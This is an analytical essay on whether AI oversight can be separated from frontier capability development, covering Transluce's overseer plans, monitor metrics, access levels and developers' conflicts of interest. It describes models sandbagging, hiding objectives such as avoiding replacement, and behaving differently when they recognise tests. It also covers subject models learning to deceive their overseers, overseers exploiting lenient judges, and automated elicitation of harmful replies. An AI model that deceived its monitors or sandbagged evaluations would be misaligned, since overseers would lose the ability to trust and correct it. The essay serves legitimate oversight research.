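# Separating AI oversight from the development of general AI capability

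## What AI oversight is and what separating it from capability would mean

AI oversight is the work of finding out what an AI system does, what it could do and why, by testing it, monitoring it or inspecting its inner workings. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this work themselves. They know their products best, and they have a financial stake in the result. Some researchers argue that people outside these companies could build strong oversight tools without first building a very large AI model of their own. Whether they are right depends on what overseers look for in a model and how much of it outsiders can see.

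### Training, weights and activations

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, random at first. During pre-training, developers feed the model passages from a vast body of text. Software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. In post-training, developers refine it with sample conversations, human ratings and problems that have checkable answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Further training on a small, specific set of examples is called fine-tuning.

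The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, change with every input. A single unit, or neuron, might receive the values 2 and 1, multiply them by its weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and add the results to get an activation of 0.7. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons in 80 layers. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it and read its activations.

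Nobody picks a model's weights by hand, so nobody can look up why it answered as it did. An engineer could print out every weight in Llama and learn almost nothing from the list. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, but it may not be a full account of what the network computed.

Only a few companies can afford frontier-scale training, which takes about as much computation as training the most capable current models did. This training mainly produces general capability, or broad ability across tasks such as reasoning, coding and research.

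### Testing, monitoring and investigation

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by when it happens. Auditors test a model before release, monitors watch it in use, and investigators work out what went wrong after an incident. Testing often involves elicitation, a search for inputs that make the model show a given behaviour or its full ability. A monitor is a person, model or tool that reads a system's activity and flags anything suspicious. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists four places to look: the activations, the chain of thought, the system's actions in the outside world, and the messages that AI systems send each other.

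It is uncertain how long current oversight tools will stay informative. After interviewing 25 experts and reviewing the literature, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse. For example, models can increasingly recognise a test and behave differently during it, and future designs might reason in internal states that no human can read. The likelihoods of these problems are expert judgements, but the problems still make it risky to assume that a tool that works on today's models will work on later ones.

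Most monitors produce a score, and someone must decide how high a score warrants action. Suppose a monitor rates eight records of a coding assistant's work from 0 to 100 for suspiciousness. The three records that contain sabotage score 90, 70 and 40, and the five harmless ones score 80, 50, 30, 20 and 10. There are fifteen ways to pair a sabotaged record with a harmless one. The 90 is higher than all five harmless scores, the 70 is higher than four and the 40 is higher than three, so the sabotaged record scores higher in twelve of the fifteen pairs. That fraction, 0.8, is the monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1.

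Suppose the reviewers flag everything above 60. They catch two of the three sabotaged records and wrongly flag one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. If they lower the threshold to 35, they catch all three, but the false positive rate rises to 40%. The AUROC is 0.8 either way, because it measures the ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold.

The false positive rate matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If 100 records in 100,000 contain sabotage, a monitor that catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1% produces 90 real cases and 999 false alarms, so about one flag in twelve is genuine. Researchers need cases where the right answer is already known to measure either the catch rate or the false positive rate, which is one reason they plant flaws in models.

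### Three questions about a model

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who co-founded the research organisation Transluce, proposed in early 2026 that most oversight consists of answering three questions: what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. Overseers can ask each question about a model's outputs, internals or training data. For example, if a shop's customer-service chatbot promised someone a refund the shop does not give, overseers could ask what the chatbot said, what else it could have said, and why it made the promise.

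| | Outputs | Internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened?** | In which of last month's chats did it make such a promise? | Which activations were high when it did? | Which training examples mention refunds? |
| **What could happen?** | What kinds of message would draw the promise out of it? | What messages would produce the same activations? | What extra examples would give it the habit? |
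| **Why did it happen?** | Does the promise disappear if the same customer writes politely? | Does it disappear when researchers suppress one of those activations? | Does it disappear after retraining without certain examples? |

Even the simplest of these needs preparation, because people first have to agree on what counts as a promise. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, makes the same point about sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user, which people find surprisingly hard to define. Transluce, which she co-founded, built Docent, a tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour into a detailed written test for it.

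Her example of the second question is more serious. Transluce trained one model to search for situations where another, Qwen, would encourage a user to harm themselves. The search produced a message in the voice of an anxious, depressed person, and Qwen replied by recommending a specific act of self-injury. Such replies are rare, so a tester reading ordinary conversations would probably never have found one.

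### The separation claim

The separation claim is that people can build strong oversight tools without advancing or matching frontier general capability. In Steinhardt's version, oversight has to be at least partly separable from capability, so that good oversight assistants need not wait for general progress in AI. Such an assistant would only have to be extremely good at helping humans examine other models, not better than humans at everything, and its builders would train it on large amounts of data about that task. Steinhardt (2026), in the September talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, gives examples of questions people might ask it, such as whether a model has an objective it would not reveal if asked directly.

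He promised two benefits. Researchers could do good safety work without racing to the frontier, and many more groups could take part, including ones free of the conflict of interest that comes with building the system under examination. A developer could deliver the first benefit without the second by building a small, specialised overseer in-house and using it only on its own models.

In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine gave a standard definition of a conflict of interest in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest might be the patient's welfare. For someone testing an AI model, it is getting the right answer about the model. Secondary interests include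 money, promotion and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits. The conflict exists even if the secondary interest never affects anyone's judgement, and people may not notice when it does. Saying that a developer has a conflict of interest therefore describes its situation and is not evidence that its staff are dishonest.

Not every interest creates a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* limits the term to positions in which other people rely on someone's judgement, so a scientist's enthusiasm for a topic does not count as one by itself.

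People in this position often reply that others should judge their results, not their finances. The committee answered that most of those affected cannot judge the results, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This seems only to restate the problem for AI, where few outsiders can check a developer's safety findings. But it also shows why the separation claim matters, because outsiders with good tools of their own could check some of those findings directly and rely less on the developer's word.

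*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' conflict of interest as structural, because the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding whether its system is too risky to release. According to the paper, company statements may benefit from inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, and the outside assessors who may have that credibility often lack the access. Outsiders also have stakes. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and Steinhardt gives the hope of separating oversight from capability development as a reason for co-founding Transluce.

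### Three kinds of dependence on the frontier

An oversight tool can depend on frontier AI in different ways. Its builders may have to train a frontier-scale model themselves, which takes an enormous computing budget. They may only need someone else's model as a helper, for example to write test questions or to act as a judge (a model that scores whether an output meets a written criterion). For that they need a paid account and a supplier who keeps it open. Or they may need access that only the developer of the subject model (the model under examination) can grant.

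Interpreted strictly, the separation claim rules out only the first. But Steinhardt also wanted oversight that does not have to wait for general progress, and a tool that needed an ever stronger helper would not provide that.

Transluce's July 2026 plan, *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes an oversight tool that would avoid the first dependence but not the other two. It would learn from the results of about a billion small experiments on a subject model, with roughly 100,000 different programs each run on some 10,000 inputs. It would start with one to eight billion parameters (weights) and grow to perhaps 100 billion, well short of frontier scale.

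One sample experiment checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test. The program prompts Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write 20 tasks. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label that calls it a safety evaluation and once without. A smaller open-weight model grades the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the average grade is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program records sandbagging. The overseer has to predict which kinds of task will produce such a drop.

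The plan uses a large commercial model as a helper and would again use an AI assistant to turn published papers into new experiments. This dependence looks fairly weak, since the plan also names an open-weight model as a possible judge. However, Transluce has not measured what would be lost by switching.

Access to the subject model is the tighter constraint. The sandbagging test requires only prompting the model and reading its replies, but other experiments require reading or overwriting its activations, or fine-tuning it. One stage of the overseer's training also requires the exact probabilities that the subject model gave to its words. Anyone can do all this with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to allow it. Transluce has yet to show that such a tool would work.

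### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access, which is often all that outside evaluators get, lets them send inputs to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the internals, so they can read activations and fine-tune the model.

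*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access, which here means it holds the system's logs. It can trace the instructions, the documents the assistant retrieved and the actions it took, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much less confidence than the firm or the developer.

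The meaning of "white-box access" is not quite settled. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of it, as do Brundage and colleagues, while Charnock and colleagues treat training data separately, as information about the model. The narrower usage, in which white-box access covers only weights and activations, avoids some confusion, because a person can download an open-weight model without knowing what text it was trained on.

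Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives two examples of what black-box testing can miss, both about models that recognise a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. When they removed passages about being under evaluation, the rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while methods that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time.

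Apollo tests models for deception and would use the access it is asking for, so it has an interest in its own recommendation. The o3 result is still strong evidence, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the behaviour change. The Mythos figure is weaker evidence, because a tool that reads activations can be wrong and nobody has an independent record of when the model had recognised a test.

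Developers have reasons to limit access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that a leak could expose trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and that even word probabilities can reveal something about its design. They suggest that developers could offer certain white-box tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. These tools would help overseers answer questions about the model itself. But Schwettmann points out that overseers also need records of real use, or a realistic simulation of users, to learn how often a dangerous situation arises in practice.

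## Theoretical arguments for and against separation

Steinhardt's case for separation starts from the fields where AI has improved fastest. In two of them, programming and mathematics, developers have had almost unlimited training material from public code and from maths problems whose answers a computer can check. He argues that oversight has the same advantages. An AI system produces endless data about itself, and facts about the system can be hard to discover but easy to confirm. If a computer can confirm them, it can also supply the rewards in training. He therefore thinks a narrow overseer could be strong.

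He thinks waiting for general progress would not be enough, because by the time ordinary chatbots can give superhuman help with oversight, the systems that need oversight will be superhuman too.

### Whether plentiful data makes a good overseer

The supply of training data seems to affect what a model is good at, though unevenly. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 language models, each trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, to see whether performance gaps between different kinds of text closed as training compute increased. Gaps between academic subjects narrowed towards zero. Gaps between regional varieties of English changed depending on the size of each population, roughly as one would expect if ability follows the amount of available text.

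The dialects fit Steinhardt's argument better than the academic subjects do. If weak subjects catch up through general training alone, oversight might too, and special data would only speed this up. That could still be very valuable, since the danger is that oversight develops late. But these models were tiny by current standards and none was trained in oversight, so the study is only indirect evidence.

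The builders of an AI overseer have to produce informative data through experiments, because most of the plentiful raw data shows models behaving normally. A single collection of AI agents' transcripts in Docent can hold 400 million tokens, and researchers can record the activations of every neuron in an open-weight model as it reads trillions of tokens of web text. But a million ordinary chats may not contain one case of the behaviour the overseer needs to learn about.

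Data about one model may also be of limited use for the next. Transluce plans to test whether learning one oversight task helps with another, but not whether learning about one subject model helps with another. If learning about one model helps little with the next, the builders would have to repeat much of the work whenever a developer released a new model.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Suppose an overseer model is looking for a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware into a program. It may have to try thousands of requests, but a reviewer can check whether one worked just by reading the code. A judge model can do this automatically and score the result. Training can then use the score as a reward, adjusting the overseer's weights to make high-scoring requests more likely.

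Claims about causes can be tested in the same loop. If the overseer says a chatbot falsely promised a refund because the customer was rude, a program can generate many polite versions of the customer's message and count how often the promise disappears.

This argument is convincing when a search finds a dangerous behaviour and much weaker when it doesn't. A request that produces malware proves that the assistant will sometimes write malware, but a long search that finds nothing proves very little, because a better searcher might have succeeded. People deciding whether to release a model usually want to know that a dangerous behaviour is absent or extremely rare, and no single example can establish that. One of Transluce's main measures of progress, the propensity bound, has the same limitation. It estimates a lower bound on how readily the subject model shows a behaviour, so a better search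 can raise the estimate but can't show that the true figure is low.

### Turning oversight into prediction

Language models became broadly capable by learning one simple task, predicting the next token, and developers can generate unlimited examples of it from ordinary text. Transluce's July 2026 plan proposes an equally general task for oversight, in which the overseer learns to predict what short Python programs will print. People or an AI assistant write each oversight question as a program that does something to the subject model, measures what happens and prints the results.

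The plan rests on the hypothesis that any well-defined oversight question can become a problem of Bayesian inference about the output of such a program. Transluce calls this hypothesis "oversight as inference." Bayesian inference means working back from an observed result to the probabilities of its possible causes.

One example is the sandbagging check, which starts from a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and compares a model's grades on 20 such tasks with and without a safety-evaluation label. It prints "True" if the average grade is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

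An overseer needs to reason in the other direction, inferring what kind of task it was from the fact that the gap was large. A next-token predictor can only predict what comes later in a text, and the program needed the task description at the start. Transluce's program therefore still runs from cause to effect, but prints the effect first and the cause afterwards. In the finished record, the task description comes after the word "True", so predicting the next tokens means inferring the cause.

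Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose Transluce runs the program 10,000 times with three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs that print "True" | Share of all "True" runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 6,000 | 60 | 10% |
| Computer security | 3,000 | 300 | 50% |
| Biology | 1,000 | 240 | 40% |

The word "True" appears 600 times in these records, and a description of security tasks follows it in half of the cases. To predict well, an overseer trained on the records has to learn the percentages in the last column. Bayes' rule gives the same percentages, but the overseer doesn't need to be taught the rule. For security, multiplying the share of runs (0.3) by the chance of a large gap in those runs (0.1) and dividing by the overall chance of a large gap (0.06) gives 0.5.

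The example also shows a weakness, which is that the result depends on the mix of tasks. Biology tasks produce a large gap 24% of the time and security tasks only 10%, but security accounts for more of the "True" runs because Transluce happened to run more security tasks. With equal numbers of each, biology would account for about 69% of the "True" runs, even though the subject model would be the same. The plan acknowledges that an unnatural mix of inputs could lead to poor inferences. It suggests taking inputs from real conversations and web pages or having a language model write them, and treats the choice as an unsolved problem.

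### What the printed answers mean

Transluce points out that this training data can never be "wrong", because the answers come from running the code. That is true of the printed value, but the value may not answer the question someone had in mind. The sandbagging check could also mislead in several ways.

The label might lower the grades for a reason other than sandbagging, for instance by making the subject model more cautious. A model may also recognise a test that carries no label and hold back in both conditions, in which case the gap is close to zero and the program wrongly reports no sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this second problem will get worse. It examined the activations of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that signs of test recognition grew steadily clearer with size.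 This shows that larger models hold more information about being tested, though not that they act on it.

Chance can also cause errors. If a model's two grades for the same task typically differ by about 3 points at random, the average over 20 tasks will pass the 1.5-point threshold in a little over 1% of runs even when the model never sandbags. When real sandbagging is rarer than that, most of the "True" results will be false positives. Repeating the suspicious cases with more tasks would remove most of these, and the plan has people rerun the code before they trust an answer.

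The hypothesis covers only questions that are already well defined, and much of the difficulty of oversight lies in defining them. More data would not fix a bad definition. For example, to find objectives that a model wouldn't admit to, Transluce suggests a program with two judges. One scores whether the model's replies advance some goal, such as avoiding replacement, and the other scores whether the model denies having that goal when asked. The program flags the model if both average scores exceed 0.6. But a reply can advance a goal by accident, so the program could flag a model that recommends against a risky software migration and honestly says that it doesn't care about being replaced.

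### What the training would cost

Transluce's target of 100,000 programs comes from an estimate that there are at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning and that an AI assistant could turn each into about ten experiments. The code need not follow the paper faithfully, since the results come from running the code. The programs would produce a billion records of about 1,000 tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total.

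Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, each parameter requires about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to compute the model's prediction, and about four more to compute how the parameter should be adjusted. An overseer with 30 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³ operations.

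Transluce would work up to this in stages. It hopes to see gradual improvement with scale, as happened with GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table applies the same formula to the largest overseer in each stage, assuming 1,000 tokens per record.

| Step | What should improve | Records | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Single tasks, such as elicitation | 10,000 | 8 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
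| Stage 2 | Learning about 100 tasks helps with each one | 100,000 | 30 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Stage 3 | New tasks without task-specific training | 10 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Full set of records | Broad oversight ability | 1 billion | 30 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ |

The early stages are very cheap, so the idea could fail without wasting much money. Failure may be hard to recognize, though, because Transluce expects success on difficult tasks to stay at zero until the overseer reaches a certain size, and a method that will never work looks the same at first. Transluce therefore plans to track smoother measures, such as the propensity bound, which should start rising before the first successes.

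Leading developers rarely publish how much computation their newest models took, but Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, gives a rough yardstick. It would regulate large companies that develop models requiring more than 10²⁵ operations, about 56 times as many as the 30-billion-parameter overseer required. The newest frontier models probably exceed this threshold by a wide margin. Judged on training computation alone, the overseer is clearly not a frontier-scale project.

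But the formula leaves out the cost of pre-training any existing model Transluce starts from, which somebody else has already paid. It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, later rounds of training by trial and error and, most importantly, running a billion experiments.

Each run of the sandbagging check needs 40 replies from the subject model. If all billion experiments needed as many and each reply were 500 tokens long, the subject would write 20 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a small subject with 7 billion parameters would need 2.8 × 10²³ operations, more than the overseer's training used. The 32-billion-parameter judge would need another 1.3 × 10²⁴ just to read the replies. Together, the two models would use almost nine times as much compute as the training run, not counting a billion requests to Claude to write the tasks.

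Many experiments would take much less computation because they only read activations from a single input, but those that fine-tune the subject model could take more. The total also depends heavily on the subject model. One that used a trillion parameters for every token would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to write the same replies, well above Anthropic's threshold. An overseer's builders can avoid training a frontier-scale model and still need a great deal of computation to study one, unless they run far fewer experiments.

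### Whether a narrow overseer can be a strong one

Steinhardt presented the first results in his September talk. The oversight assistants had up to 1.1 trillion parameters, eleven times the largest size in the July plan. He also presented scaling laws for hard tasks such as elicitation. These laws describe how performance changes with size, data or computation.

These results show that training such large overseers is practical, but they complicate the argument for separation. Steinhardt had earlier said that one reason to trust overseers was their smaller size, since small models seem less likely to develop strange properties of their own, but an assistant with 1.1 trillion parameters is not small. Training it on the full trillion tokens would take up to 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, two-thirds of Anthropic's threshold, though a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need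 fewer.

The size of an overseer model doesn't settle whether oversight can be separated from general capability development. A group that starts from a large open-weight model gets most of that model's general capability without doing frontier-scale training itself. The important question is how much of the overseer's skill comes from the starting model and how much from the oversight data. Researchers could test this by training equally capable models on different amounts of oversight data, and models of different capability on the same data. If the starting model matters most, oversight will lag behind the frontier, because each improvement will have to wait for a better open-weight model.

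Whether oversight can be separated from general capability probably depends on the task. Steinhardt's preferred evidence for separation is a small trained explainer that beat the much larger GPT-4 at describing what individual neurons respond to, a skill that few people need for anything else. By contrast, any overseer needs a good knowledge of cryptography to recognise a subtle flaw in cryptographic code. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues model an overseer's skill as a function of its general intelligence, with plateaus where more intelligence makes no difference. This assumption may describe general-purpose overseers well, but it hardly allows for the specialist that Steinhardt has in mind.

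### Misbehaviour that nobody can verify

Automatic rewards need a judge that can recognise the right answer, but some misbehaviour could fool even experts. A model might exploit a flaw in a coding test so cleverly that professional programmers accept its solution, or it might do safety research slightly worse than it could. An overseer can't learn to detect such misbehaviour from examples that everyone labels wrongly.

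Steinhardt replies that overseers can build up from simpler concepts that people can verify. If an overseer understands each component of a model's reasoning and how the components combine, it may be able to explain a complicated process that nobody could check as a whole. Transluce's programs can call the overseer, so one experiment can use the results of another. For example, to find the pattern of activations that represents "this text comes from an evaluation", an inner program would call the overseer to get texts that strongly produce a candidate pattern. An outer program would then use a judge to check whether those texts look like evaluations.

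This is a reasonable research strategy, but errors can accumulate. If a conclusion depends on five steps and each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A harmful plan also may not divide into parts that look harmful, or even relevant. For example, three changes to a program can each look harmless but together create a security hole.

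### Deceived overseers and lenient judges

The argument so far leaves out the possibility that a capable subject model might learn to deceive its overseer, especially if developers train it against the overseer's verdicts. This training makes the forms of cheating that the overseer catches less common, but leaves the forms it misses. Even an overseer that is superhuman at judging answers could therefore be deceived as the subject model improves.

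If developers used the overseer only for audits, the subject model would have less chance to learn the overseer's weaknesses. The overseer would also be much less useful, because developers could use it to find bad behaviour but not to train that behaviour away. Steinhardt prefers to learn which training data leads to which behaviour and to fix the data. That works only when the cause is identifiable and the developer is willing to retrain.

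The overseer may also learn to exploit its own judge, because training gives it a higher reward for examples the judge accepts, even by mistake. Transluce wants to use a judge that needs little compute for most of the training and one that needs more for the final answer. The two may still make some of the same mistakes, since both are language models.

The reward formula provides another defence. Suppose the overseer has to find prompts that make a model switch languages in the middle of a reply without being asked. It proposes a distribution q over prompts x and replies y, and its reward is the average of

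log p₀(x) + log p(y|x) − log q(x, y) + λ × judge's score.

Here p₀(x) is the probability that such a prompt would occur naturally, and p(y|x) is the probability that the subject model would give that reply. Subtracting log q(x, y) rewards variety, so that the overseer doesn't propose the same example every time. The number λ sets the weight of the judge's verdict.

Transluce illustrates this with an imagined session in which λ is 5. At first, the overseer asks openly for a mixture of English and Spanish and proposes forced replies. The judge gives these 0.09 out of 1, and log p(y|x) is −13.8, a probability of about one in a million. The overseer then tries questions that contain a foreign phrase, such as a grandmother's saying in Spanish. The score rises to 0.44 and log p(y|x) to −5.8, or about one in 330. The more natural reply gains 8 points for its probability, while a perfect score from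 the judge is worth only 5, so stuffing a reply with foreign words to raise the judge's score would usually lose more points than it gained.

The formula does not correct for natural replies that the judge misclassifies. If a subject model often makes harmless jokes and the judge classifies them as threats, the overseer will receive the maximum score for finding jokes. Someone has to read a sample of the results, and Transluce intends to show the evidence to people.

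### When an oversight tool becomes a training tool

The separation claim also requires that oversight tools do not advance general capability, which may be harder to satisfy. For example, a program that reliably detects when a coding model has cheated on a task is useful for oversight. Developers could also use it in training to reward only real solutions, which would make the model more capable.

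Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) notes that safety researchers often debate whether developing RLHF "really" was safety research, because it also made models more valuable. Anthropic believes that it was, and that later safety methods would have been impossible without it. Both sides can be right, because RLHF helped make models behave better and also helped turn them into products that paid for larger ones.

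An oversight signal can also improve safety when developers train on it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested a method that uses a lie detector while training models on preferences between answers. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But when the training data differed from the data used to build the detector, the detector could flag too many honest answers for review to be practical.

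Reuse can also damage the signal. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its software had accidentally exposed models' chains of thought to the process that calculates training rewards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's estimates that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Because this was not a controlled experiment, other differences between the models could have contributed.

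Outside groups need open oversight tools to check developers' work, but developers can use the same tools as reward signals in training. Keeping a tool secret from developers would be difficult if running it on their models required their permission. The harm from publishing a tool depends on how directly it helps developers improve their models. A tool that finds flaws in training tasks is immediately useful for building better models, while one that estimates how often a model hides its objectives has less obvious commercial value.

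### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety research needs frontier models, and it gives this as a major reason the company exists. *Core views on AI safety* points out that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposing sides to help a judge decide. Researchers also need large models to see how their methods change with scale and, if such models prove very dangerous, to collect convincing evidence of the danger.

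*The Checklist*, a later essay from inside the company, states more explicitly that safety work there relies largely on access to frontier technology. A failed training run or a missed technical advance would therefore set back safety too.

Most of these are reasons to study frontier models, which a group can do without training them if a developer gives it enough access. Debate and similar methods need capable helper models, but outside groups can use open-weight models, which are now stronger than any model that existed when Anthropic wrote the 2023 essay. The remaining argument is practical. Developers have the newest models first, with full access to the weights, and no outsider can count on getting the same.

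Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report adds benefits that have little to do with research tools. It argues that a competitive company can work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, while people outside such a company could only theorise about this. It also claims that such a company has more credibility with policymakers. The report's examples include Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Petri is an awkward example because anyone can use it, though Anthropic might not have built it so well without its own models to practise on.

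The August edition has a section on the same subject, which according to Mowshowitz adds both Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview and its Project Glasswing, an effort to protect critical computer systems from the kind of hacking the model makes possible. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the project as arguably the company's founding idea in action, in which a developer that cares about safety encounters a dangerous ability first and has time to prepare others. This is a real advantage of being at the frontier, but it concerns what a company does with a dangerous model. It doesn't show that outsiders need such a model of their own to build good tests.

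The February report also describes the downsides. Competitors can copy Anthropic's models by training on their outputs, infer how the models work, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that the business is profitable. The company concluded that the benefits of its work to society outweigh the downsides, and Mowshowitz reports the same conclusion in August. He sees some merit in the claimed benefits, but says that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about them.

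In February, Anthropic wrote that it might have to rely more on its list of benefits if the risks from its models rose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an internal system that appears to be more powerful than its best released model and that it does not plan to release. As Anthropic argued in 2023, the most dangerous behaviour may well appear first in systems like this one. If so, outsiders could have an excellent overseer but no way to use it on the model that most needs examining.

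## Experiments with small models trained to examine other models

Most of the direct experimental evidence for the separation claim comes from Transluce and its collaborators, who have trained specialised overseers since 2024 and tested them on open-weight models. They have an interest in the claim being true, so it matters exactly what each experiment compared.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

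Steinhardt's favourite example began with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted a short English description of what makes each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fire (take a large value).

They first searched a million chats and a large sample of web text for the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly. A language model called the explainer read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the relevant words highlighted, and wrote several candidate descriptions. A second model, the simulator, then read a description and some new passages and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

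For one neuron, the explainer's suggestion of terms related to technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, while its suggestion of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The pattern was easy to miss because the passages covered unrelated subjects in several languages.

The researchers used these scores to train better explainers. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best ones. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the improved model's best descriptions of another 8,000 neurons. The resulting open-weight explainer scored slightly higher than the commercial model it had learned from.

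The paper measured the small specialist against GPT-4o-mini, though Steinhardt has described it as beating GPT-4. GPT-4 was used in the earlier method that Choi and colleagues built on, from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where it described neurons in the much older GPT-2. Those descriptions scored 0.151 on average. Choi and colleagues report far higher scores, but warn that the two studies used different subject models and texts.

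The comparison with GPT-4o-mini still supports the weaker claim that special training can replace some general capability. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the fine-tuned version's results with 50. But OpenAI found that more capable explainers scored higher on average, so general capability also helps with this task.

Choi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 100 neurons with those of a human expert, one of the authors. The model's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and submitted the best, while the model's were chosen from 25. Because the test didn't use the 8-billion-parameter explainer, the result is only weak evidence about how well that model performs.

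The descriptions may also suit the simulator better than they suit people. The researchers had trained the simulator on similar machine-written descriptions, so it could have learned to respond to phrases that would tell a human reader very little. When they rescored the descriptions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had no such training, the automatic ones still scored higher, by 0.38 to 0.34. Steinhardt thinks the descriptions probably do exploit the simulator to some extent, although the higher-scoring ones also looked better to him in spot checks. The advantage over the expert is probably real but small, and it would be more convincing if people had used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour themselves.

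### Searching for prompts that cause misbehaviour

Other experiments tested what a model could do. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to write prompts that would draw a chosen reply from a subject model, usually Llama 3.1 8B.

Finding a prompt that produces a given reply is hard, but anyone can run the model on a prompt to see its reply. The researchers therefore ran Llama on many ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the reply. Transluce's later plan for a general overseer uses the same reversal. In its next stage of training, the investigator wrote several prompts for each target reply, and the training favoured those that made the reply most likely.

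This worked, but the investigator often converged on telling Llama to repeat the target text. When the researchers penalized strategies it had already used, it found others. To get the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", for example, it began a quotation from J.K. Rowling and left Llama to finish it.

On a standard set of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. They also got Llama to make specified false statements in 85% of cases. These rates are impressive, but both models date from 2024. Repeating a phrase on command is also very different from the failure that worries overseers most, in which a model does something harmful that nobody asked for.

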